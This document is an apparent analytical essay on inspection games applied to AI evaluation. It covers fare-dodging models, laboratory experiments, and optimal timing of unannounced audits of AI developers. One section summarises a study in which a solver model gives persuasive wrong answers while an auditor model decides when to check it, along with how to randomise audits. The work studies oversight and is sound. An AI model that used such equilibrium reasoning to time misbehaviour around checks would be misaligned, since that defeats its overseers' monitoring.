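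The Munich model also gives a rare chance to compare the equilibrium with a real inspection system. According to Avenhaus, checks were about as frequent as the model predicted. In equilibrium, the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors exactly, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that passengers differ in how often, when and how far they travel, and that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, which would mean that the checks were not random enough.

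### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the penalty result with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a potential thief. They played 30 rounds with changing partners, 15 with a small penalty and 15 with a large one.

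A theft brought the thief 5 points. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in one condition and 25 in the other. Thieves kept what they had stolen even when caught, so the small penalty left them only 1 point worse off than an honest player. Theory predicts that people steal half the time under either penalty, and that inspectors inspect 83% of the time under the small penalty and 20% under the large one. The second experiment reversed the order of the conditions, starting with the large penalty. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

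| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, small penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, large penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, small penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, large penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors cut back when the penalty rose, as the theory predicts and Becker's model doesn't. But they cut back far less than predicted, and theft fell as well. The penalty had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection.

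Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who choose whatever would have paid best against their past opponents. Theft and inspection swung widely from round to round but averaged out at the predicted rates. When random noise made up about half of each decision, the simulated rates looked like the human ones. Noise that affected only the players' estimates of what others would do didn't fit. The comparison is loose, and other explanations could probably fit four pairs of ranges just as well, so the reason the exact prediction failed is much less well established than the failure itself.

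*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) appears to report the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations. It adds that the participants learned only slowly. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) used a later experiment with 200 people to test the other half of the theory, which predicts that a bigger reward for catching thieves will reduce theft without changing the inspection rate. Theft did fall, but inspections also became more common. In both experiments, then, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also, as common sense would suggest, to their own.

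An evaluator and a developer deal with each other for years, so strangers who meet for one round are a poor model of them. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015), pairs of people played the game repeatedly as employer and employee. In the single-round equilibrium, the employer inspects 75% of the time and the employee shirks 75% of the time. Employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time.

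This doesn't refute the theory, because repetition creates further equilibria. For example, the employer can choose not to inspect as long as the employee shirks only once every set number of rounds, and both return to the one-round equilibrium if either breaks the pattern. An evaluator and a developer who deal with each other repeatedly could likewise settle into a tolerated rate of lapses, which might be lower than the rate the one-round formula gives.

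In other versions of the experiment, the employer could spend up to 5 points after an inspection to reward or punish the employee, who gained or lost three times as much. A selfish employer would never spend the points, so these options don't change the single-round equilibrium. But adding either option reduced shirking to 29%. When employers could give rewards without inspecting first, shirking fell to 15%, while punishments without inspection worked no better than those after it. An AI evaluator that can offer something a developer wants, such as a favourable public report, may therefore get more compliance than the simple game predicts, though it would need good evidence before publishing one.

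### The same equilibrium between two AI models

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to the training of AI models, with models as both players. A *solver* answers questions and may give a persuasive but wrong answer. An *auditor* decides whether to send the answer for a costly check. Training rewards replace fines and gains, and they make some behaviours more likely whether or not the models reason about the rewards.

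In equilibrium, the probability of an audit is the solver's extra gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward for a good verdict and its punishment for a bad one. This is the earlier *G*/(*G* + *F*) in other symbols. If a false alarm carries no extra penalty for the auditor, the solver misbehaves with a probability equal to the cost of an audit divided by the reward for a catch, which corresponds to *c*/*H*. As in the earlier penalty result, punishing the solver more severely weakens the auditor's incentive to audit. Agarwal and colleagues also allow for checks that err, in which case the result depends on how much more often a check rejects a bad answer than a good one.

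The equilibrium isn't stable in general. The models change a little with every training step, and if they drift away from it, nothing necessarily pulls them back. People who train models have an advantage over a regulator because they can choose both the auditor's and the solver's rewards and keep changing them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added an outer program that picks among eight sets of rewards during training, based on which has recently produced the best results.

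They tried this on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor could write a test meant to break the program. With changing rewards, the share of problems on which the solver offered a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. That share ended at about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver trained without an auditor.

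On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver gave wrong programs on 56.8% of tasks, compared with 84% under one of the fixed sets of rewards. The rate was lower partly because the solver declined more often, and it also solved fewer problems than under those fixed rewards. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once. The experiment supports changing the rewards during training, but it didn't test whether the models audit and misbehave at the rates in the formula.

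They also propose randomly inspecting the auditor. A judge would check every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it lets through. The sample is drawn after both models have acted, and neither sees the result. The auditor could not then hide the solver's mistakes by never flagging anything.

### Why would an indifferent player choose the right odds?

In equilibrium, the developer gets 0 on average whether it complies or lapses, so it has no reason to lapse in exactly 10% of periods rather than 5% or 50%. Yet if it lapsed in 11%, the evaluator would want to evaluate every time, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Rasmusen finds this more troubling than the common complaint that people don't really toss coins, because mixed strategies require only that actions look random from outside.

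One way round the problem is to imagine many developers. If one in ten always lapses and the rest never do, an evaluator that can't tell them apart faces the same odds as before, and no company has to randomise. Rasmusen points out that each group must contain a whole number of players. A lapse rate of 10% would therefore need at least ten developers, and there are too few frontier developers for this reading to be of much use. It also doesn't explain why any particular company is among those that lapse.

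The economist John Harsanyi gave a better answer in 1973. Real players know their own payoffs but can only guess at each other's. A developer's gain from a lapse depends on things like how far behind schedule a team is, and an evaluator's costs depend on who is free that month.

To see how this works, take the example with *d* = 1 and add two private numbers. Lapsing brings the developer an extra *x*, whether or not the evaluator catches it, and an evaluation costs the evaluator 1 + *y*. Each number is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*s* and +*s*, independently of the other, and only the player concerned sees it. The developer should lapse if

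2 + *x* − 10*p* > 0,

and the evaluator should evaluate if

10*q* > 1 + *y*.

Each player now follows a cut-off rule. In equilibrium with *s* = 0.1, the developer lapses whenever *x* is above about 0.081, and the evaluator evaluates whenever its cost is below about 0.942. Each player strictly prefers its action, except in the unlikely event that its number falls exactly on the cut-off, so neither needs to randomise. But because neither can see the other's number, each player's choice looks random to the other.

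| Private differences of up to | Evaluator evaluates | Developer lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 20.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.01 | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| Mixed equilibrium, no private differences | 20% | 10% |

As the differences shrink, the frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi proved that this happens in almost all games with finitely many strategies. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) apply the same idea to games played over several moves by adding a small independent shock to each player's payoff at every possible ending.

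Harsanyi's answer resolves the most serious part of the objection. An evaluator needn't believe that a company would decide at random whether to switch off its monitoring. It's enough that the company sometimes has a strong reason to do so and that outsiders can't tell when, which seems true of large AI developers.

It is less convincing as a defence of the exact numbers. The differences have to be private, but some things that make a lapse tempting, such as an announced launch date, are visible from outside, and an evaluator could choose to evaluate then. Both players also have to know the odds they face. The participants in Leipzig hadn't learned them after 30 rounds, and no evaluator has examined a frontier developer from the inside close to 30 times. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, regards game theory as a study of the concepts people use to reason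 about conflict, so he would not ask it for accurate forecasts.

Larger private differences also undermine the penalty result. If they can be as large as 1, raising *F* from 8 to 18 cuts the lapse rate from 5.8% to 2.9% and the evaluation rate from 28.8% to 14.7%. Both rates also fell in the laboratory. A regulator therefore shouldn't conclude from the simple formula that penalties are useless, but should expect them to lose some of their effect if evaluators respond by evaluating less.

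Harsanyi explains why the evaluator's choices might look random, but not why it should evaluate in 20% of periods. In the spring-or-autumn game, tossing a fair coin protected the evaluator whatever the developer did. Evaluating in 20% of periods doesn't protect it here, because it would average −8.2 against a developer that always lapsed. If its evaluations never miss a lapse, it can guarantee itself −1 by evaluating in every period, and −1 is also its average in equilibrium. An evaluator that chooses afresh in each period therefore gains nothing from randomising in this game, though it could gain a good deal if it could announce its probability of evaluating and the developer believed it.

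## Several possible dates and a limited number of evaluations

The evaluator in that game could evaluate in every period if it was willing to pay for each evaluation. Real evaluators more often have a fixed number of visits per year, so each visit leaves one fewer for later, and the developer can count the visits.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, analysed this situation. The inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes Dresher's game as the earliest known inspection game that unfolds over time. The version below comes from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), which extended Dresher's model and solved it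 with explicit formulas.

The year has *n* periods, and the evaluator can run *m* evaluations. In each period the evaluator decides whether to run one, while the developer decides whether to lapse. Neither sees the other's choice until the period is over, when the developer learns whether an evaluation took place. An evaluation always detects a lapse in the same period but never one from an earlier period.

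Suppose for now that the developer wants to lapse at most once. It gains 1 if the lapse goes undetected, loses *b* if the evaluator detects it, and gets 0 if it complies all year. The game is zero-sum, so the evaluator's payoff is the negative of the developer's. The evaluator can run up to *m* evaluations without reducing its payoff.

### From one long game to many small ones

A complete plan for a year of this game is complicated, because it has to cover every possible history of visits. But the only things that matter for the future are how many periods and how many evaluations remain. Write *v*(*n*, *m*) for the value of the game to the evaluator when *n* periods and *m* evaluations are left and the developer hasn't lapsed yet. The choice in the next period is then a game in four boxes, with the evaluator's payoffs as follows:

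| | Developer complies | Developer lapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluate** | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | *b* |
| **Don't evaluate** | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

If the developer lapses, its one lapse either succeeds or fails, and that settles the outcome. If it complies, the players go on to a shorter game, and the value of that game goes into the box. Game theorists call a game with this structure *recursive*.

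Two shorter games need no calculation. If no evaluations are left, the developer lapses without being caught, so the value is −1. If there is an evaluation for every remaining period, the developer complies and the value is 0. Working backwards from the end of the year gives all the other values.

Take quarters as periods, with one evaluation a year and *b* = 1. If two quarters remain and the evaluator hasn't come yet, the boxes contain these numbers:

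| | Developer complies | Developer lapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluate** | −1 | +1 |
| **Don't evaluate** | 0 | −1 |

An evaluator that evaluates now with probability *p* gets an average payoff of −*p* if the developer complies and 2*p* − 1 if it lapses. These are equal when *p* = 1/3, which gives the game a value of −1/3. That value goes in the lower left box of the game with three quarters left, where the same calculation gives *p* = 1/4 and a value of −1/2. Repeating the calculation for the full year gives *p* = 1/5 and a value of −3/5.

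Von Stengel's formulas give the answer directly for any number of periods and evaluations. Let C(*n*, *i*) be the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *n*, and let

*s*(*n*, *m*) = the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*.

As long as there are some evaluations left but fewer than the remaining periods, the evaluator should evaluate now with probability

*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*),

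and the value of the game is

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*).

For four quarters, one evaluation and *b* = 1, *s*(4, 1) = 1 + 4 = 5 and *s*(3, 0) = 1, so the probability is 1/5. Since C(3, 1) = 3, the value is −3/5, as before.

### Four quarters and one evaluation

The best schedule for the year looks like this:

| Quarter | Chance of an evaluation if none has happened yet | Chance as seen from 1 January |
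|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2/5 |

A developer that lapses in the first quarter gains 1 with probability 4/5 and loses 1 with probability 1/5, for an average of 3/5. If it plans to lapse in the second quarter instead, there is a 1/5 chance that the evaluator has already come and the lapse is safe, a 1/5 chance that the evaluator comes that quarter and catches it, and a 3/5 chance that the evaluator comes too late to find anything. The average is again 3/5, and the same is true for the third quarter.

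The developer can also wait until it has seen the evaluator and then lapse. The visit comes in one of the first three quarters with probability 3/5, and the developer then gains 1. Otherwise the developer reaches the fourth quarter knowing that the evaluator must come, so it complies and gets 0. This plan also averages 3/5. Only a developer that lapsed in the fourth quarter regardless of earlier visits would do worse, averaging 1/5.

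The fourth quarter gets a double share because the developer sees an evaluation there coming and complies. The evaluation then catches nothing, and the developer loses only the gain of 1 that it gives up. In an earlier quarter, a developer whose lapse coincides with an evaluation loses the gain and also incurs the penalty, for a total loss of 1 + *b*. Each quarter therefore deters equally if the last one is 1 + *b* times as likely as any other. With a penalty of 6, the evaluator should wait until the fourth quarter 70% of the time.

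Giving every quarter the same chance of a visit, as in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, is the best rule in this game only if *b* = 0, when a caught developer has to stop but faces no further penalty. With *b* = 1, equal chances of 1/4 would give a patient developer an average payoff of 3/4 instead of 3/5, because the visit would come before the fourth quarter more often and leave the developer unchecked afterwards.

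Even with the best schedule, the evaluator does poorly. The developer randomises too, and in this example its best probabilities of lapsing happen to equal the evaluator's probabilities of visiting: 1/5, then 1/4, then 1/3, as long as there has been no visit. In the long run, the evaluator would catch a lapse in 12% of years, and the developer would comply all year in 16% and lapse undetected in 72%. Half of the undetected lapses would occur after the evaluator's visit.

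These shares assume that the evaluator counts a caught lapse as a gain. But a caught lapse usually means that deterrence has failed, so von Stengel solved a second version in which it is a loss for the evaluator, though a smaller one than a missed lapse. The evaluator's odds stay the same because, as in the one-period game, they depend only on the developer's payoffs, but the developer's odds change. If a caught lapse is half as bad for the evaluator as a missed one, the developer complies all year only 6% of the time, and the evaluator averages −0.86 instead of −0.6. As in the one-period game, raising the developer's penalty would not improve the evaluator's average. It would if the evaluator could commit to its odds in advance, because von Stengel proves that the developer then complies as long as any evaluations remain.

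### Once the evaluation is spent

At the start of the year, the developer expects to gain 0.6. If it complies in the first quarter and the evaluator doesn't visit, the figure drops to 0.5, and after another such quarter it drops to 0.33. If the evaluator visits in the first quarter and finds nothing, the figure rises to 1, because nobody will check on the developer for the remaining nine months.

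An evaluation therefore deters violations only until the evaluator uses it. Evaluating early catches any violation that quarter but leaves no deterrent for the rest of the year, while always waiting leaves the early quarters without one. The rising probabilities of 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 best balance these two risks.

This is a difficulty for any arrangement that promises a fixed number of visits. A company that hosts a three-week assessment in February, with no follow-up planned, knows in March that nobody is checking it. The same would be true under a law that requires one audit a year, to the extent that the auditor examines current practice. But if the auditor also reads old records, an audit in December may still uncover a lapse from March. The main concern is then how long a lapse goes on before somebody finds it, which a different family of games addresses.

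The length of a period also matters a great deal. In these models, it is the time the evaluator has to catch a lapse before the developer achieves its aim. Avenhaus and Krieger call this the *critical time* and trace the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimates of how long a state would need to convert nuclear material for a weapon. With one evaluation a year and *b* = 1, the developer's average gain is 0.6 if it needs a whole quarter to benefit from a lapse. If it needs only a month, the year has 12 periods and the average rises to 0.85. If it needs only a week, the average is 0.96 and the evaluation hardly deters at all. Switching off a slow monitoring system in the week before a launch would be an example of such a week-long lapse.

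A quiet period makes the next visit more likely in this game because the developer knows exactly how many evaluations are left. If the developer isn't sure the evaluator can visit at all, a quiet period can have the opposite effect. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is working normally or is short of capacity. Every missed audit makes a shortage look more likely.

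Suppose a developer thinks its evaluator is equally likely to visit in 50% of quarters or in only 10%. It puts the chance of a visit in the first quarter at 30%. That estimate falls to 24% after one quarter without a visit, 19% after two and 16% after three, even if the evaluator is trying as hard as ever. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, a long enough run of missed audits leads every firm that weighs its gains against its risks to break the rules, even though a working inspector is making its greatest effort. The run may have to be very long if the firm cares a lot about the future, and an audit that finds nothing can interrupt the process.

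There are few AI evaluators, and a developer could reasonably doubt that one has the staff for another visit this year. The evaluator would therefore benefit from showing that it has the money and people for its remaining evaluations. If spring then passed without a visit, the developer would take that as a sign that one was still to come.

### Lapses the evaluator never saw

Working backwards through the boxes assumes that both players know which box they landed in after each period, but the evaluator may not. The developer knows whether it lapsed in the first quarter. An evaluator that stayed away that quarter doesn't, so it can't tell whether the game is still going or it has already lost.

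If the developer lapses only once, the evaluator loses nothing by not knowing whether the lapse has already happened. If it has, nothing the evaluator does for the rest of the year makes any difference, so the evaluator can plan as if the lapse is still to come.

Von Stengel proved that when the developer can lapse several times, the evaluator has no reason to change its odds according to how many lapses are still to come. The formula for those odds contains only the number of periods left, the number of evaluations left and the penalty *b*. An evaluator that doesn't know how many lapses it has missed can therefore use the same odds as one that does, and the value of the game stays the same.

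Dresher solved two cases in 1962, where the inspected party wants to cheat either once or as often as possible. He gave the value of the game in each case but not the inspection odds. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had given the odds, he would most likely have noticed that they are the same in both cases. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason that covers any number of violations but did not find one, so the algebra is the best explanation available.

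This makes the schedule much more usable, because the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how much it has missed, which would be mostly guesswork. As long as its visits find nothing, it has no reason to change its odds, so it can draw all its dates on 1 January and put them in a sealed envelope. For one evaluation in four quarters, it could draw one of five slips of paper, with one slip for each of the first three quarters and two for the fourth.

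The result holds only if the penalty for each lapse is the same multiple of the developer's gain from it, though the gains themselves may differ. Von Stengel gives the example of repeated thefts of nuclear material, where the last theft is worth the most because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. A developer that secretly trains a model over several quarters might be in a similar position. If the fine were the same for small and large lapses, the best odds of evaluating would depend on which lapse came next, and the evaluator wouldn't know that.

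### A developer that lapses repeatedly

If the developer can lapse once in every quarter, with a gain of 1 each time, the evaluator keeps to its schedule but loses more. In this version the game ends when the evaluator catches a lapse, and the developer keeps what it gained before. The value is

−[C(*n*, *m* + 1) − C(*n* − *k*, *m* + 1)] / *s*(*n*, *m*),

where *k* is the number of lapses the developer intends. With one evaluation in four quarters and *b* = 1, the developer's average gain rises from 0.6 for one intended lapse to 1 for two and 1.2 for three. A fourth adds nothing, because the evaluation must fall in one of the four quarters.

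Developers with very different strategies get the same expected payoff of 1.2. A reckless one lapses every quarter from January until the evaluator catches it, and complies only in the fourth quarter if the visit still hasn't come. A patient one complies until the evaluator has visited and then lapses in every remaining quarter. It gains 3 if the visit comes in the first quarter, 2 if it comes in the second, 1 in the third and 0 in the fourth, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The patient developer passes every evaluation, so the evaluator could not infer from a clean record how the developer behaves afterwards.

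The assumption that detection ends the game matters. Von Stengel considers it realistic where a violator is watched much more closely once caught. But if a developer that is caught only takes the penalty and carries on, each quarter's lapse becomes a separate gamble that gains or loses 1 and has no other effect. To keep an unrestrained developer indifferent, the evaluator would then have to come with probability 1/2 in each of the first three quarters until it had used its evaluation, so it would usually use it early. The developer would gain the equivalent of about 2.1 undetected lapses a year on average, instead of 1.2. Before settling on a schedule, an evaluator should therefore find out whether a bad report would lead to closer monitoring of the AI developer or only to brief embarrassment.

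### If the developer can't see the visits

The developer's advantage comes from being able to count the evaluations, so it shrinks if the developer can't see them happen. Avenhaus and Krieger mention instruments and remote surveillance as examples of inspections that can go unseen. An evaluator working inside an AI company can't go unnoticed, but one who samples a live feed of the company's monitoring data from outside might.

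If the developer cannot tell when an evaluation has taken place, the best schedule is random, with the same chance of an evaluation, *m*/*n*, in every period. If an evaluation always detects a lapse in the same period, a lapse worth 1 gains the developer 1 − (1 + *b*)*m*/*n* on average. If this is below zero, the developer complies all year. The table compares the two situations for four quarters and *b* = 1, with one intended lapse.

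| Evaluations a year | Developer's average gain if it sees the visits | Developer's average gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is larger when penalties are high. With one invisible evaluation a year, any penalty above 3 deters the developer completely. If the developer can see the evaluation happen, no penalty is enough to do so, because there is always a chance the evaluator will come early and leave the rest of the year without evaluations. In that case, the developer still averages 0.43 at *b* = 3.

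For complete deterrence, *m*/*n* has to exceed the rate at which lapsing stopped being profitable in the one-period game. Avenhaus and Krieger apply this condition to a museum with a 12-hour night shift. A burglary takes 15 minutes, so the night has 48 periods. If the penalty is three times the gain and the guards miss nothing, the threshold is a quarter of the periods, or 12 rounds a night. That is an average of one round an hour, at times the burglars can't observe or predict.

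Seeing the evaluator's visits helps a developer only if it would call off its lapse when it expects a visit. Avenhaus and Krieger also describe a smuggler who has to cross a strait on one of several nights while customs officers patrol on some of them. The smuggler can see the patrols but can't stay at home, and the best patrol schedule is again a plain lottery. With four nights, one patrol and *b* = 1, the smuggler averages 0.5, the same as if the patrols were invisible. Seeing the visits also doesn't help a developer if evaluations are so weak that it gains on average from a lapse even during a visit. With *b* = 1, this happens when an evaluation has less than a 50% chance of detecting a lapse. If the chance is 40%, one evaluation a year limits the developer to an average of 0.8, whether or not it can see the visits.

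Evaluators that can't hide their visits could still keep the developer from working out how many are left. Von Stengel suggests, as a possible extension of his model, that an agreement could fix the average number of inspections rather than the exact number. Suppose the evaluator made a fresh draw every quarter, with a 1/4 chance of a visit each time. A visit in February wouldn't help the developer predict one in May, and the developer would average 0.5 from a lapse in any quarter, as if it couldn't see the visits at all. This is the constant hazard rate that Gandhi and colleagues simulated for nursing homes. The workload would be uneven, with no visit in about 32% of years and two or more in about 26%, so an evaluator with staff for exactly one visit a year couldn't run such a scheme for a single developer. An evaluator that covered several developers could pool its staff across them, as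 long as it kept some people in reserve for years when too many visits came up at once.

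## Choosing any moment of the year: a game with infinitely many strategies

In Dresher's game, an evaluation catches a lapse only if both fall in the same period. If the evaluator can also find older lapses in the developer's records, it cares more about how long a lapse has gone on before being found than about whether it will be found.

Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, solved the main game of this kind. The problem came from engineering, where a machine may break down unnoticed and the damage grows until somebody checks the machine. Diamond replaced the machine with an opponent that chooses when to act but, like a machine, can't tell when an inspection takes place.

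Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, and Avenhaus and Krieger state the version with one evaluation as follows. The year runs from 0 to 1. The developer starts a single lapse at time *s*, and the evaluator makes one unannounced visit at time *t*. Each picks its date at the start of the year without knowing the other's. A second, thorough evaluation at the end of the year finds any lapse for certain. The developer's payoff is the time its lapse goes undetected:

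- *t* − *s* if the lapse starts before the visit (*s* < *t*)
- 1 − *s* if it starts at the same moment or later (*s* ≥ *t*)

The game is zero-sum, and the developer always lapses at some point, so for now the only question is for how long.

A rule like this, which gives the payoff for every pair of dates, is called a *payoff kernel*. This one has a jump, where a tiny change in the date of the visit can change the result by nine months. If the lapse starts on 1 April, at about *s* = 0.25, a visit at 0.26 ends it within four days. A visit at 0.25 or earlier does not detect it, and the lapse runs for the remaining 0.75 of the year.

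The jump also rules out an equilibrium in pure strategies. An evaluator that knew *s* would want to visit immediately afterwards, but there is no first moment after *s*, so it could always do better by halving the delay. A developer that knew *t* would start either on 1 January or right after the visit. Nash's theorem doesn't cover games with infinitely many strategies, and some games with jumps have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies, but this game does have a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

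### Working out the odds

The evaluator needs a probability density *h*(*t*) for the time of its visit. The probability that the visit falls in a very short period around *t* is *h*(*t*) times the length of that period. As in the smaller games, the best *h*(*t*) leaves the developer indifferent between its options.

Suppose the developer is about to start at time *s* and considers waiting a very short time *δ*, say a day. Waiting costs it *δ* of undetected time whenever the visit comes. But with probability *h*(*s*)*δ* the visit falls within that day. A developer that waited can then start just after the visit and carry on for almost 1 − *s*, while one that didn't wait has its lapse found almost at once. The cost and benefit of waiting are equal if

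*h*(*s*) × (1 − *s*) = 1, so *h*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*).

The density of the visit time rises during the year because a developer gains less from dodging a late visit. The chance of a visit therefore has to increase for that gain to make up for what the developer loses by waiting.

The probabilities must add up to 1. Between the start of the year and some date *b*, they add up to −ln(1 − *b*), which reaches 1 at

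*b* = 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.632,

where *e* ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. In a calendar year, this is 19 August. The evaluator comes in January with a probability of about 9% and in July with a probability of about 18%, but never after 19 August.

A developer that starts its lapse on 19 August has certainly missed the visit, so the lapse lasts until the end of the year, which is 1/*e* ≈ 0.368 of a year, or 134 days. Every earlier start gives the same average, and any later start gives less. The evaluator can therefore use these odds to keep the developer's average lapse to at most 0.368 of a year.

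They are easy to use. Avenhaus and Krieger's recipe is to draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and visit at time 1 − *e*^(−*u*). If *u* is 0.5, for example, the visit is on 24 May.

The developer's best odds follow from the same reasoning with the roles reversed. Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that the lapse has started by time *t*, and suppose the evaluator considers putting off its visit by *δ*. If the lapse is already under way, it lasts *δ* longer. If it starts during the delay, the evaluator catches it almost immediately instead of missing it for the rest of the year. The evaluator is indifferent if

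*G*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) × *G*′(*t*),

where *G*′ is the rate at which *G* rises. The solution is *G*(*t*) = *G*(0)/(1 − *t*). Since the developer has no reason to start after the last possible visit, *G* must reach 1 at the cut-off, which makes *G*(0) equal to 1/*e*. The developer should therefore start on 1 January with probability 0.368 and otherwise spread its start over the period up to 19 August. This guarantees it an average of at least 0.368 whatever the evaluator does.

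The two guarantees are equal, so the value of the game is 1/*e*. If both sides play this way, the evaluator finds the lapse at the unannounced visit in 63% of years and at the year-end evaluation in the rest.

### Fixed, uniform and best dates

An evaluator that picked a date in the middle of the year would limit the developer to half a year, even if everyone knew the date. The table compares several ways of choosing the date, assuming the developer knows the rule and responds as well as it can.

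| When the visit takes place | Developer's best start | Average undetected time, in years | In days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visit before the end of the year | 1 January | 1 | 365 |
| Known date in mid-year | 1 January or right after the visit | 0.5 | 183 |
| Any moment of the year, all equally likely | 1 January | 0.5 | 183 |
| Any moment up to mid-September, all equally likely | Mid-April | 0.414 | 151 |
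| Diamond's odds | Any time up to 19 August | 0.368 | 134 |

A date drawn uniformly from the whole year is no better than the known date. A developer that starts at *s* averages (1 − *s*²)/2 against it, which is highest at *s* = 0, so the developer can start on 1 January and get half a year on average without guessing the date. Uniform timing does poorly because 37% of visits take place after 19 August, and a December visit shortens a lapse that began in January by less than a month.

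An evaluator that wants a simple draw can avoid most of this waste by excluding the last three and a half months of the year. A uniform draw up to mid-September gives about two thirds of the improvement over a known date that Diamond's odds give.

These comparisons assume that harm is proportional to time. Diamond gave an explicit solution for that case and a way to compute the best odds when harm grows differently. Suppose a lapse that lasts twice as long does four times the harm, and a full-year lapse counts as 1. A known mid-year date then allows harm of 0.25, while the uniform draw over the whole year allows 0.33, which is worse than not randomising. The odds above allow 0.20, less than either, but they are no longer the best possible.

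A low average can also hide very long lapses. With a known mid-year visit, no lapse lasts more than six months. With Diamond's odds, the evaluator might visit in the first week of January and miss a lapse that starts the week after and lasts until December. An evaluator that mainly wants to avoid the longest lapses could reasonably prefer the known date.

### From three possible dates to any moment

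Real evaluators have to book staff and travel, so they choose from a limited number of dates. Krieger studied a version of the game with *N* possible dates, evenly spaced through the year. The evaluator still visits only once, and the developer can start its lapse on 1 January or on any of these dates. If both choose the same date, the visit misses the lapse.

With three possible dates, at the end of the first, second and third quarters, the evaluator's best probabilities of visiting are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A developer that starts on 1 January then gets one quarter before the visit with probability 1/3, two quarters with probability 1/2 and three with probability 1/6. This averages 1.83 quarters, or 0.458 of a year. Starting right after the first or second date gives the same average.

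| Possible dates | Average undetected time, in years | Last date the evaluator uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.600 |
| 7 | 0.410 | 0.625 |
| 12 | 0.392 | 0.615 |
| 40 | 0.376 | 0.634 |
| 100 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Any moment | 0.368 | 0.632 |

With two possible dates, the evaluator does no better than with a known mid-year visit, but with twelve it gets more than four fifths of the possible improvement. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to be ready to visit at any moment, as long as it can choose from about one date a month.

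The figures in the table approach 1/*e*, but it isn't obvious that they have to, because moving the visit by a minute can add most of a year to the lapse. If small changes in a date always caused small changes in the payoff, a fine grid of dates would clearly approximate a free choice well. Krieger remarks that the limit can be guessed but has to be proved.

Krieger's technical report of the same title (2008) contains the proof, which bounds the solution for each *N* from above and below. The last date the evaluator uses, counted from the start of the year, is more than (1 − 1/*e*)*N* and less than (1 − 1/*e*)(*N* + 1) + 1. For *N* = 100 these bounds are 63.2 and 64.8, so the last date is the 64th. The developer's average must then lie between 37 and 38 grid steps of 1/101 of a year each, or between 0.366 and 0.376 of a year. As *N* grows, the steps shrink and both bounds on the average approach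 1/*e*. Krieger used similar bounds to prove that the probabilities approach Diamond's odds for both players. He also proved that the average never rises as *N* grows.

Krieger nevertheless warns against using the continuous odds when the number of possible dates is finite, however large. In the later monograph, Avenhaus and Krieger instead suggest drawing a moment from the continuous odds and moving it to the nearest possible date. The disagreement matters if there are few dates. With three, rounding lets the developer average 0.495, so the evaluator loses nearly all the benefit of randomising. With twelve, the developer averages 0.408 instead of 0.392, which most evaluators could probably accept.

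### More than one hidden visit

Diamond also solved the game for any number of visits before the end of the year. Random dates help more as the number of visits rises. The table compares random dates with known, evenly spaced dates, which allow an undetected time of 1/(*k* + 1) with *k* visits.

| Visits before the year-end evaluation | Known, evenly spaced dates | Best random dates, visits hidden | Reduction |
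|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.214 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 40% |
| 12 | 0.077 | 0.041 | 47% |

For large *k*, the value is very close to 1/(2*k* + 2/3), about half of what it is when the developer knows the dates. A developer that knows the dates starts right after a visit and has the whole gap until the next one. If it doesn't know them, it starts at a more or less random point in a gap and gets about half of it.

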